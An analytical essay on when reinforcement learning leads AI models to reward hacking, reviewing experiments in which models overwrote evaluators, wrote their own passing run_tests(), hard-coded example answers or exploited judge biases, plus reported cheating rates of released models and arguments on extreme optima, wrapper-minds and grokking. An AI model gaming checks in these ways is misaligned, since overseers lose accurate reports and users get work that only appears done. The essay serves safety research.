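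Gupta and Joshi draw a general lesson from this study, that a policy too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn it. As a statement about coverage, this is true almost by definition, but the original evidence for it is thin. Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation when they used the small checker without fine-tuning, although it too accepted many planted nonsense answers. They suggested the policy's weakness only as a hypothesis. Yet the same starting policy had learned to write braces for the fine-tuned checker, which accepted gibberish less often (10.6%, compared with 20.8% for the checker without fine-tuning). Chance differences in what each run tried could explain equally well why exploitation appeared with one checker and not the other.

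A controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, is more convincing. They altered a checker for arithmetic problems so that it accepted wrong answers containing a chosen trigger. Accuracy ended at 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", compared with 85.6% with an unaltered checker. It leveled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening "Certainly". The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Across these experiments, the damage depended on how often the starting model used the trigger multiplied by how much extra reward the trigger brought, a product that also appears in the softmax policy gradient formula.

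Other studies in the review found grading errors that models did not learn to exploit during training. In one, badly written program tests raised a model's training reward, but the share of wrong programs that passed them did not grow over 800 steps. In another, researchers planted eight biases in language models that judged written answers. Models trained with these judges learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

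### The onset of cheating

The largest experiment on when cheating begins, reported in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), covers 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3. The models trained on programming problems with a loophole that the prompt nearly revealed. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but it didn't show the function. A model could receive full reward by writing its own version that passed any solution. *SimHack* defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheated.

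A model that cheated more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Coverage is only one factor in how fast cheating spreads, which also depends on the score each cheat receives. Suppose that one of 16 attempts at a problem cheats and that every pass, honest or not, earns a reward of 1. If 12 other attempts pass honestly, the average reward is 13/16, and GRPO gives the cheat a score of about 0.5. If all the others fail, the average is 1/16 and the same cheat scores about 3.9. Cheating therefore spreads fastest where honest success is rare. Deng and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why cheating took over early when training went from easy problems to hard ones. In that order, the hard problems come together at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

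More attempts per problem could also make the onset earlier, because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up at least once. Choosing the order of problems carefully delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, with the same model and the same loophole.

In a second version of the experiment, the prompt showed a few example tests, and any program that passed them got full reward. Many early programs passed the examples but were wrong in general. Programs that hard-coded the example answers were much rarer at first, but they came to dominate. One program, which was supposed to count the ways to color a grid, returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for nearly everything else. Hard-coding presumably won because it passes the examples reliably, while a program with an unintentional error passes them only by luck.

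Longer training does not necessarily lead to more cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that models cheated less on easier programming problems, and that doubling the training on these problems from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the rate. A model that already solves a problem honestly has little to gain from cheating on it, because the honest solution earns the same reward.

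Models take longer to learn loopholes that require more work to use. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes one set of experiments in which the prompt leaked the answer to each problem, either directly or as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. With the direct leak, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each added stage of calculation delayed this further.

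Models can also exploit loopholes using skills they learned earlier in training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models trained on programming tests with three loopholes first got better at judging whether their own code was correct, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at reasoning about exploits. Persistent cheating began only after that. When the researchers blocked some loopholes, the models switched to the remaining ones. This is some evidence that training can build the skills needed for behavior that a model could not produce at the start, although the loopholes were simple.

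### Cheating rates in released models

Finished models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results for 25 scenarios. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities from separate tests by the Center for AI Safety, ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

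Gray Swan says models often learn reward hacking in training, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That is plausible, but the company's tracker does not isolate training as the cause, because the models differ in size, data, training tasks and safety training. It also lacks a comparison between two copies of one model, like the one Helff and colleagues made. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes somewhat closer to isolating the effect of training. Its comparisons, which include DeepSeek-R1-Zero, link reinforcement learning to substantially higher rates of cheating on identical tasks.

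Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own tests and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the language model that monitors the runs may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in cybersecurity tests, the institute found that cheating depends substantially on a model's training techniques, including alignment training, as well as its capability. If so, training a strong model does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating.

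### Distance from the maximum reward

All the behaviors in the training experiments were unintended. The table applies the other two grades to six of them.

| Behavior | Unusual at the start? | Help in finding it | Close to the maximum reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for targets | Almost certainly | Points for every target | Unknown |
| Making the check always pass | Yes | Fewer than 200 examples | Fairly close |
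| Changing the target number | Probably | Both files open to editing | Unclear |
| Listing the trains by name | Probably | None reported | Unclear |
| Answering with a brace | Probably | None reported | Unclear |
| Using a leaked answer | Not reported | The answer in the prompt | Yes |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next token, but 85.0% of the time when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as models do during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report cases in which unintended behavior took over more completely. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini with an evaluator it could overwrite, by the end it cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems honestly. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, 94.26% of a model's outputs were eventually just the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept.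 If nearly all the attempts in these last two studies were rewarded, both models were earning close to the maximum reward.

So training can nearly maximize a reward whose best policies include ones nobody wants. In these cases, though, the loophole made the maximum easy to reach, because the same edit to the checking program works for every set of numbers, whereas an honest model has to find a different expression for each. If a policy that has learned this edit earns 0.963 on average and the maximum is 1, even a perfect alternative would add only 0.037, so training would barely push toward a rare and more elaborate scheme, as with flooding the workshop.

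Scores without such a low ceiling would test edge instantiation better. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that pursued "impossibly high scores" by exploiting bugs in scoring code or subverting the task setup. METR, an independent evaluator, was testing finished models, which found these exploits while working on the tasks. Their behavior therefore shows what a trained system may look for, but not how close training came to the optimum of its objective.

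None of the exploits in the training experiments was a long scheme that earned nothing until it was complete. Only the boat's exploit required a long sequence of coordinated actions, and the game rewarded the boat at every target. The language models' exploits took a few words or a few lines of code.

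## What the differences mean for the worry about extreme solutions

The models that METR tested found their exploits while working on tasks after training, so processes other than gradient descent can also drive a score to an extreme. Yudkowsky's worry covers every process that ranks options and picks the top one, but random-label fitting is evidence only about gradient descent.

### Three places to maximize a score

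During training, gradient descent changes the parameters θ to raise the policy's average score. Later, with θ fixed, a model that can plan may compare several plans and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. People or software can also search from outside the model by drawing n outputs, scoring each one and keeping the best, as when a team samples a thousand programs and ships the fastest.

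These processes treat a rare and slightly better option very differently. In the cauldron example, flooding the workshop raises the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. If a model proposes flooding once in a million attempts, gradient descent barely pushes toward it, because the push depends on how often the model floods and on how much better flooding is than the average. A ranking ignores both numbers. A planner that considers both plans, and estimates them correctly, picks flooding whether the margin is 0.0009 or 0.9. An outside search picks it whenever it turns up among the n outputs, which happens with probability

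1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

That is 0.1% for a thousand outputs and 63% for a million.

The search needs good estimates to tell the two plans apart. If it tried each plan 1,000 times, both would have a perfect record about a third of the time. With 10,000 trials of each, pouring would fail ten times on average and flooding once, which is a clear difference. Poor estimates therefore give some protection against this particular extreme, but the plan that scores highest in a long list of noisy estimates tends to have a score that is too high by mistake.

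Yudkowsky argues that a single ranking stage is enough to produce an extreme solution, even in an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. A component that suggests plans might rank them by how little disk space they take up, and the smallest plan might happen to flood the room. The agent might also build a second agent that maximizes the expected score, because that plan would meet the threshold too.

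The random-label network ranks only ten labels and doesn't predict the consequences of choosing one, so we can't infer from its perfect fit what happens when a trained system ranks plans.

### Pope and Ruthenis on ideal training

A more ambitious argument claims that strong enough training produces a system that itself maximizes the reward. Its advocates and critics use the term "wrapper-mind" for a general problem-solver attached to one fixed goal. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) opposed this picture of advanced AI, and Thane Ruthenis replied with *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*.

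Ruthenis grants that simple habits can earn a high reward R in a few environments. But he argues that if the environments are varied enough, any collection of habits will eventually score badly in one of them, and training will correct it. Only a system that represents R and works out how to pursue it would need no correction. Training in environments with scarce resources would then remove the system's other goals, because resources spent on them would be unavailable for pursuing R.

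Quintin Pope, who with Belrose wrote the essay against counting arguments, made two objections in the comments. The first is that nobody trains large models to anywhere near zero loss, because the computing would cost too much, and he expects the same to be true of superintelligent models. The second is that R does not determine the outcome of training. If R gives high reward for taking drugs but the model never tries them, training never pushes it toward them, and it can settle into a drug-free policy that gets less than the maximum reward.

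Pope could make a stronger argument that training won't reach zero loss. *How much do language models memorize?* mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure measured on far smaller models, it could memorize about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. The unpredictable part of ordinary text is surely much larger than that, so if the figure holds at this size, no amount of computing would bring the training loss to zero. But this limit applies to predicting text, and a model can be far from zero loss on its training text and still come close to the maximum of some later reward, as the models that learned to rewrite their own tests did.

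The objection about untried acts matters more. Suppose ordinary behavior earns a reward of 1, taking the drug earns 10, and the model takes it once in a billion attempts. A training run of a million attempts then has a 0.1% chance of including the act, and until it does, the reward of 10 has no effect. Pope's wording is slightly too strong, because a network uses the same parameters for many acts, so rewarding one can make another more likely, even one the model has never tried. For example, training on easier search problems enabled Prakash and Buvanesh's model to solve harder ones it had never solved before.

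Ruthenis accepts that practical training won't produce a pure wrapper-mind, but he argues that the closer training comes to the ideal, the closer the result will come to a maximizer of R. He means a system that seeks what R rewards, not the reward signal itself. In the maze game from the research on misgeneralized goals, he would expect ideal training to produce an agent that looks for cheese, whereas actual training produced one that relied on location.

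"Closer" needs a measure, and the obvious one, distance from the best possible score, fails because a policy can score close to the optimum without behaving like it. In the cauldron example, a policy that carefully pours four buckets is within 0.0009 of the best possible score, yet it behaves nothing like the optimal policy. A policy that floods the workshop clumsily and succeeds 99% of the time scores worse, although it behaves much more like the optimal one. The argument also gives no way to tell whether a training run with thousands of environments and little exploration is closer to the ideal than a run with a single environment and a great deal of exploration.

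Another commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* similarly complains that the claim predicts nothing, because whenever training produces something other than a maximizer of R, a defender can reply that the training wasn't strong or varied enough. Ruthenis concedes that the ideal may have been the wrong way to frame his point. He turns instead to environments so varied that no stored set of habits would fit in the model's memory.

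Varied training environments quickly separate goals that conflict fairly often. If two goals recommend different behavior in 2% of training levels, the chance that 100 random levels include none of these is 13%, and for 500 levels it is about 0.004%. This fits the CoinRun result, in which moving the coin in 2% of the levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. But variety doesn't by itself replace exploration, which leads a model to try different actions in the same situation. If the chance of trying the drug is one in a billion in each of a million different environments, the chance that the model ever tries it is still only 0.1%. Variety helps here only if the model is likely to try the drug in some of the environments, perhaps because it starts one step away from it.

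Some algorithms guarantee enough exploration. The tutorial *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes one that finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of exploratory steps that grows roughly as S²A, where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. A room with ten on-off switches has 1,024 situations, so with four actions S²A is about 4 million. With 30 switches it is about 5 × 10¹⁸. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) defines a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account. A criterion based on this measure is necessary and sufficient for an agent to act optimally in the long run across a class of environments. This suggests that an agent can skip whatever has no bearing on its reward, and that Pope therefore asks for more than necessary when he demands that it try every rewarding course of action arbitrarily often. But the agent couldn't skip a drug that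 gives ten times the usual reward on these grounds, because the drug does have a bearing on its reward.

The argument from limited memory has a different weakness. A model that can't store all the habits it needs must have some general method of working out new ones, and Ruthenis expects training to aim that method at R. His critics in the thread reply that the method could be a tool that accepts any goal. A system with some other goal X that earned high reward only to get through training would use the same tool and get the same score. This seems only partly right to me, because a reward can still favor R over goals that visibly reduce reward during training, though not over goals that never do.

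By the end of the exchange, Ruthenis endorses a summary in which variety is one of several influences that push toward a maximizer. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction that any particular training run will produce a maximizer.

### Grokking and distant optima

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* relies on a different kind of evidence. It mainly argues that a capable enough system will earn high reward in training whatever its goals are, so the reward puts no pressure on those goals. It also argues that a system which began to do this early, while its goals were decent, would not keep them, because training would replace it with a better-designed agent whose goals could be anything. This replacement requires gradient descent to reach the better design from far away.

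The support for that last step comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. According to the post, the gradient pointed partly toward the general solution from the start of training, so gradients might point toward even very distant optima. The post adds that it is unclear how general this is.

The best-known analysis of grokking bears out half of this. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network turned out to add by rotating around a circle. To score a possible answer c to the sum of a and b, it adds up waves of the form

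cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Every wave peaks at the right answer, and the waves largely cancel out elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies throughout the training run. For the first 1,400 epochs it did badly, while the full network memorized its examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it steadily improved with only those frequencies, although the full network's training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell sharply only after that. So the general solution developed gradually, starting long before the sudden improvement. But the network made no measurable use of the five frequencies during memorization. A faint trace of them may have been there, but the experiment doesn't show that the gradient pointed toward the general solution from the start. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence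 from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) gives evidence against this, at least for two-layer networks, where memorization has to come first because it produces the gradient from which useful features develop.

It also matters what moved the network during the long flat stretch. The training loss was already tiny, but the sum of the squared weights was falling, and the networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other regularization. With the settings Nanda and colleagues used, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, so a weight that the loss does not hold in place shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that, in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay, training after memorization looks for the smallest weights among the solutions with zero loss. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay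 Clock*, solves the late phase exactly for linear models. Along certain directions the training predictions do not change at all, weight decay is the only force left, and the time to generalize scales as

(1 − β)/(ηλ),

where β is the momentum, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the weight decay. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait. Kim found the same scaling in modular addition.

The cubic curve x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2), which fits its three training points for every k, is a small example of this effect. Suppose k starts at 1 and weight decay, applied only to k, multiplies it by 0.999 at each step. After 4,600 steps, k is about 0.01 and the output at x = 10 has dropped from 730 to about 17, while the outputs at the three training points haven't changed. Weight decay needs no distant optimum to guide it, because it shrinks the weights from wherever training happens to be, and shrinking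 k moves the curve toward the sensible one, y = x.

Weight decay doesn't fully explain grokking in every setting. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which generalization is delayed even without weight decay, and according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal role of weight size is unclear. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits the data with its initial features and learns better ones later. In their account, the delay requires initial features poorly suited to the task, a network that is slow to change them, and an intermediate amount of data. These conditions are rather special, and none of them implies that gradients generally point toward remote optima.

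Song and Ye treat grokking as a competition between learning a rule and memorizing the data. They timed how long small transformers took to learn division modulo a prime and how long the same models took to memorize an equal quantity of random labels. Where learning the rule was faster, the models generalized without delay, even when they had room to memorize the data. Models began to grok consistently at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning the rule. Song and Ye predicted from their measurements that no model size would grok consistently above a prime of about 168, and at 197 and 199 none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs. So the general solution is often easier to reach, and any delay in finding it depends on the size of the model and the data.

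Grokking happens on tasks where every example comes with its correct answer. The memorized and general solutions both have almost no training loss, so the change from one to the other is little evidence about finding higher scores. It is relevant to the post's title, though. Even if reward puts no pressure on a system's goals, the parameters that store them need not end up random, because weight decay and other weak pressures will still act on them. The post allows for a bias toward goals with short descriptions, but nobody knows which goals these pressures would favor.

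### A planner that training never perfected

None of this shows that weak optimization makes a system safe. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* explains that once training ends, a planner's actions depend on the objective it uses to compare plans, and no longer on the training objective. For example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red may skillfully navigate to red objects when placed among blue doors and red objects.

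The same thing can produce an extreme solution. Suppose developers train a robot to fill a cauldron, with a reward of 1 if the cauldron holds at least 40 liters at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise. The practice workshop has a bucket and a 40-liter barrel. The robot acquires a simple planner that predicts how much water each plan will pour and picks the plan that pours the most. It spills some of the water in one episode out of five, so its average reward is 0.8 when training stops. The developers then move it to a workshop with a valve that opens onto a canal.

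| Plan | Water the planner predicts | Reward by the training rule | Possible in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 liters | 0 | Yes |
| Pour half the barrel | 20 liters | 0 | Yes |
| Pour the whole barrel | 40 liters | 1, unless it spills | Yes |
| Open the valve | 40,000 liters | 1 | No |

The robot opens the valve, though no flood raised its training score and training stopped well short of the maximum. Its policy could be called extreme all along, if the policy includes what the robot would do in places it had never been. More practice in the first workshop wouldn't have helped, because a robot that never spilled a drop would have scored a perfect 1.0 and still opened the valve. Less training might have helped, if it had left the robot unable to plan.

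Yudkowsky expects this kind of trouble whenever an agent gains new options. An agent that values human smiles may make people happy while it has no other way to get smiles. Once it can build at molecular scale, the plan that produces the most smiles is to cover everything in microscopic smiley faces.

The example assumes that training produces a planner, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* says that the conditions for this are very poorly understood. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* doubts that planners would be competitive, since comparing plans takes far more computation than following learned habits. Ruthenis replies that a system can do both, as a person decides to make coffee without planning each hand movement. His reply is more convincing than the objection, now that models reason for hours about a single proof. Weak optimization offers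 some protection because poor training usually produces poor planning, but this doesn't help when a model has learned to plan from one kind of training and picked up a rough goal from another.

### When the original inference would hold

If a particular objective has an extreme optimum, it can still be sound to conclude that training will produce that optimum. This depends on whether training can reach it.

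Suppose a scheme has ten stages, and a model that has completed one stage has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next. If training rewards only the completed scheme, the model would complete it about once in 10¹⁰ attempts. If training rewards every stage, the model finds the first within about ten attempts. Once training has made that stage reliable, the model needs about ten more attempts to find the second, and so on, for a total of roughly a hundred attempts plus the training in between. Partial credit thus lets the model learn one stage at a time instead of having to find all ten by chance in a single attempt. A sequence of tasks can have the same effect without partial credit, if a model that has learned one task can sometimes succeed at the next.

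Without either of these, the starting model must already produce the whole behavior now and then. Developers can partly check this by sampling. If 10,000 outputs contain no example of a behavior, developers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But at that rate, the behavior would appear about 300 times in a training run with a million attempts. A sample with no examples is reassuring only if it is large compared with the training run.

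Search makes up for low coverage. A run with N attempts will probably find behaviors with a probability above 1/N, and an outside search or a stronger model can find rarer ones and supply them as training examples. Fewer than 200 examples of cheating were enough for the models in *Countdown-Code* to learn it. The three places of maximization can therefore reinforce one another, since one model's search can supply the coverage that another model's training lacked.

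Even when training has a route to an extreme solution, that solution must yield noticeably more reward than ordinary behavior. An extra 0.0009 for flooding the workshop is too little, but a robot rewarded for every liter would gain far more by flooding it. Many real objectives probably fall between these cases. For example, if the reward were a company's monthly profit, a small deception that brought in a little money would raise the reward immediately, and training could then lead to larger deceptions step by step.
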